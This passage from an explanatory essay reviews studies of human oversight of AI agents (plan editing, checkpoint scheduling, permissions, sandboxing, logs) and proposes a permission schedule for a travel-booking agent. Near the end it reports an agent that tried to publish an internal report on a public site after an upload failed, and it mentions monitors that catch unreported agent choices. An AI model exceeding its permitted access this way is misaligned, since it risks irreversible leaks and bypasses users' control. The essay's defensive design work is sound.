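*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both and some could do neither. The plan had a flaw in each of the three tasks that people considered riskier (a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a television repair) and was correct in the other three.

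Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 21% of the people who saw the flawed plans but couldn't edit them said they didn't trust the plans. The table shows how often the assistant did what the user had asked.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
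| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but average plan quality fell slightly because people damaged plans that had been correct. In the alarm task, editing clearly made the results worse. In the currency exchange task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second. Few people split the step, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

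The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was right, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people couldn't have seen by reading the plan. The success rate rose when people could correct individual actions, though more than three quarters of those attempts still failed.

Participants lost no money of their own on a bad exchange. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was far less reliable than current models, so the failure rates are out of date, but people's readiness to trust a neat numbered list has probably changed less.

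### Where to put a check during a task

In a check partway through a task, the user usually judges whether the work so far is right, rather than whether the agent may take the next action. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where such checks save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually searched the log from the start for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

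Each check takes time, but a mistake found late takes longer to trace and redo. Zhou and colleagues' model finds the cheapest balance. Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected remaining time is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* · *R*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ · (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*(*m* − 1))

Here *c* is the time the check takes, and *P* is the probability that every step since the last check is correct, which is the product of the steps' success rates. The sum covers each step *m* where the first mistake could be. *P*ₘ is the probability that the first mistake is at *m*, *D*ₘ is the time to find it, and *F*ₘ is the time to correct it and redo the steps up to *j*. *R*(*k*) is the expected time from step *k* onwards if later checks are in the best places. The model starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards.

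In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and checking, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the model checks after steps two, three and five.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. In a simulated environment, an agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each type of task twice with a mistake in the same place, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. They also did one run without a mistake.

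The model's checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. Each check was also quicker, since people only had to consider the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's checks and seven preferred a check at the end.

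Six of the seven runs contained a mistake, which favoured checking along the way. With a more reliable agent, the model would schedule fewer checks and save less. People can also misjudge how often to check. Some thought the shopping task was too trivial to need frequent checks, although agents often failed at it.

A larger limitation is that the model counts only time. If an agent usually pays the right amount, the model may skip a check before the payment, because it treats a wrong charge as a few seconds of extra work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's success rate. Until then, the model can help designers decide when a traveller should look over a list of flights, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the agent asks before buying a ticket.

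### Permission through the user's own act

An interface can sometimes get permission without asking a separate question. When a phone user attaches a photo to a message through the phone's own photo picker, the app receives only that photo. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) develops this idea by proposing that the operating system supply controls, such as a camera button, for apps to place in their own screens. Pressing the button both takes the picture and gives the app permission to take it. The system has to prevent apps from disguising the button or pressing it themselves.

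Such an act does well on the tests of a good click. The person knows what they handed over because they picked it, and they can decline by doing nothing. Mozilla's Firefox data provide less direct support. Users accepted most requests for the camera or microphone but very few requests to send notifications, though they may just value video calls more than notifications. A better comparison would offer the same resource in both ways.

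The agent must not be able to operate the control itself. An agent that operates the user's screen could open the photo picker and choose for the user, and its choice would not be evidence of what the user wants. The method also works only for material the user can identify in advance. A traveller can pick out the email with the conference dates, but someone who wants an agent to find every unpaid invoice can't select the invoices first.

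### Confinement, undo and delay

An agent needs fewer permissions if its mistakes can't spread. Magentic-UI runs its browser in an isolated environment, without access to the logins and history in the user's own browser. Users can list the websites it may visit, and it has to ask before going anywhere else. Many practitioners seem to want such limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded.

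Within those limits, an agent can choose actions that are easy to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs, a recycle bin instead of permanent deletion, and execution in stages. Similarly, if a mail program holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, the user can cancel a bad one without having to approve every message.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission prompt should say whether the user can reverse an action and how. Two requests to delete a folder may look identical, though one moves it to the recycle bin and the other erases it. If the prompt showed the difference, people could save their attention for the permanent deletion.

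### Reading the log afterwards

Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so these designs rely on a readable record of what the agent did. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting log, but 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Dhanorkar found that developers also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

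In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better logs help. They began with sessions in which 12 people used Magentic-UI with its ordinary log, apparently the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

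The researchers then compared three summaries of finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The sample was again 12 people, and each summary came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect which tasks were harder. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, much as participants in He and colleagues' study trusted plausible plans.

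In a third study, also of 12 people, an improved version of the list helped participants find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the ordinary log.

Logs should at least put the agent's guesses where people will see them. "I assumed you need no checked luggage" is more useful to a traveller than forty screenshots of an airline's website. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to the user, and point to the evidence. These choices include assumptions the agent made when instructions were incomplete.

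### Harms that nobody can take back

Logs and undo buttons don't help once confidential information has reached the wrong person. Even if the recipient deletes the file, they still know what was in it, and the sender can't check for copies. Anthropic's scale for grading harm in Claude Code sessions ranged from a reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, to an irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

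Anthropic also describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Automated review blocked the attempt. The user might well have approved a plan with the step "upload the report", and publishing it would have looked like a way to complete that step. Claude Code's auto mode now never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to send them must leave that mode or run the command themselves.

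Only some payments can be reversed. A shop may refund a mistaken order and a bank may reverse a fraudulent charge, but a traveller who approved the wrong date on a non-refundable ticket has probably lost the money. Permission to pay should therefore depend on the terms of the purchase as well as the price. Participants in the Magentic-UI study made a similar distinction. Six of the 12 thought the agent didn't need approval to put items in a basket, while several wanted it to ask before paying, sending an email or taking out a subscription.

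### A schedule for the conference trip

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator had three levels of control. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined high-risk tasks. The illustrative schedule below adapts these levels to the traveller who needs a flight and a hotel for a conference. It replaces supervision of the mailbox with access to a single message, because people who watch an agent easily miss things. The schedule has not been tested.

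| Step | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email with the conference dates | The traveller picks the message | The agent gets that message and no others |
| Settle dates, budget, hotel area and refund terms | The traveller edits and accepts a plan | These are matters of preference, and changes cost nothing yet |
| Search the agreed travel websites | Runs | The agent commits to nothing |
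| Narrow the results to a few flights and hotels | The traveller chooses | A wrong date found now is easy to correct |
| Fill the baskets and add a provisional calendar entry | Runs | The traveller can undo both |
| Give the airline a passport number | The traveller types it into the airline's form | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Book a refundable hotel room | Confirmed, showing the hotel, dates, price and cancellation deadline | A mistake is free to fix until the deadline |
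| Buy the flight | Confirmed, showing the passenger, times, total price and refund terms | A mistake may cost the whole fare |
| Send the itinerary to the conference organiser | The agent writes a draft and the traveller sends it | A sent email can't be recalled reliably |
| Open other emails, buy extras or send documents elsewhere | Barred | The task needs none of them |

The traveller acts seven times, but only the two bookings are ordinary permission prompts. The other five times, the traveller selects, edits, types or sends something, which is harder to do without thinking. The hotel comes before the flight because the traveller can cancel the room if the flight sells out, while a non-refundable ticket is useless if every hotel is full.

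The two prompts should also let the traveller change a detail. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting an action, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can already return an action to the user for editing. If the price rises above the agreed budget or the chosen hotel fills up, the agent has to present a revised plan. The barred actions are set in advance, and software outside the model should enforce them so that instructions on a hostile web page can't cause the agent to make an exception.

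The schedule doesn't replace the data-use setting, which the traveller needs to check before the agent reads the conference email.
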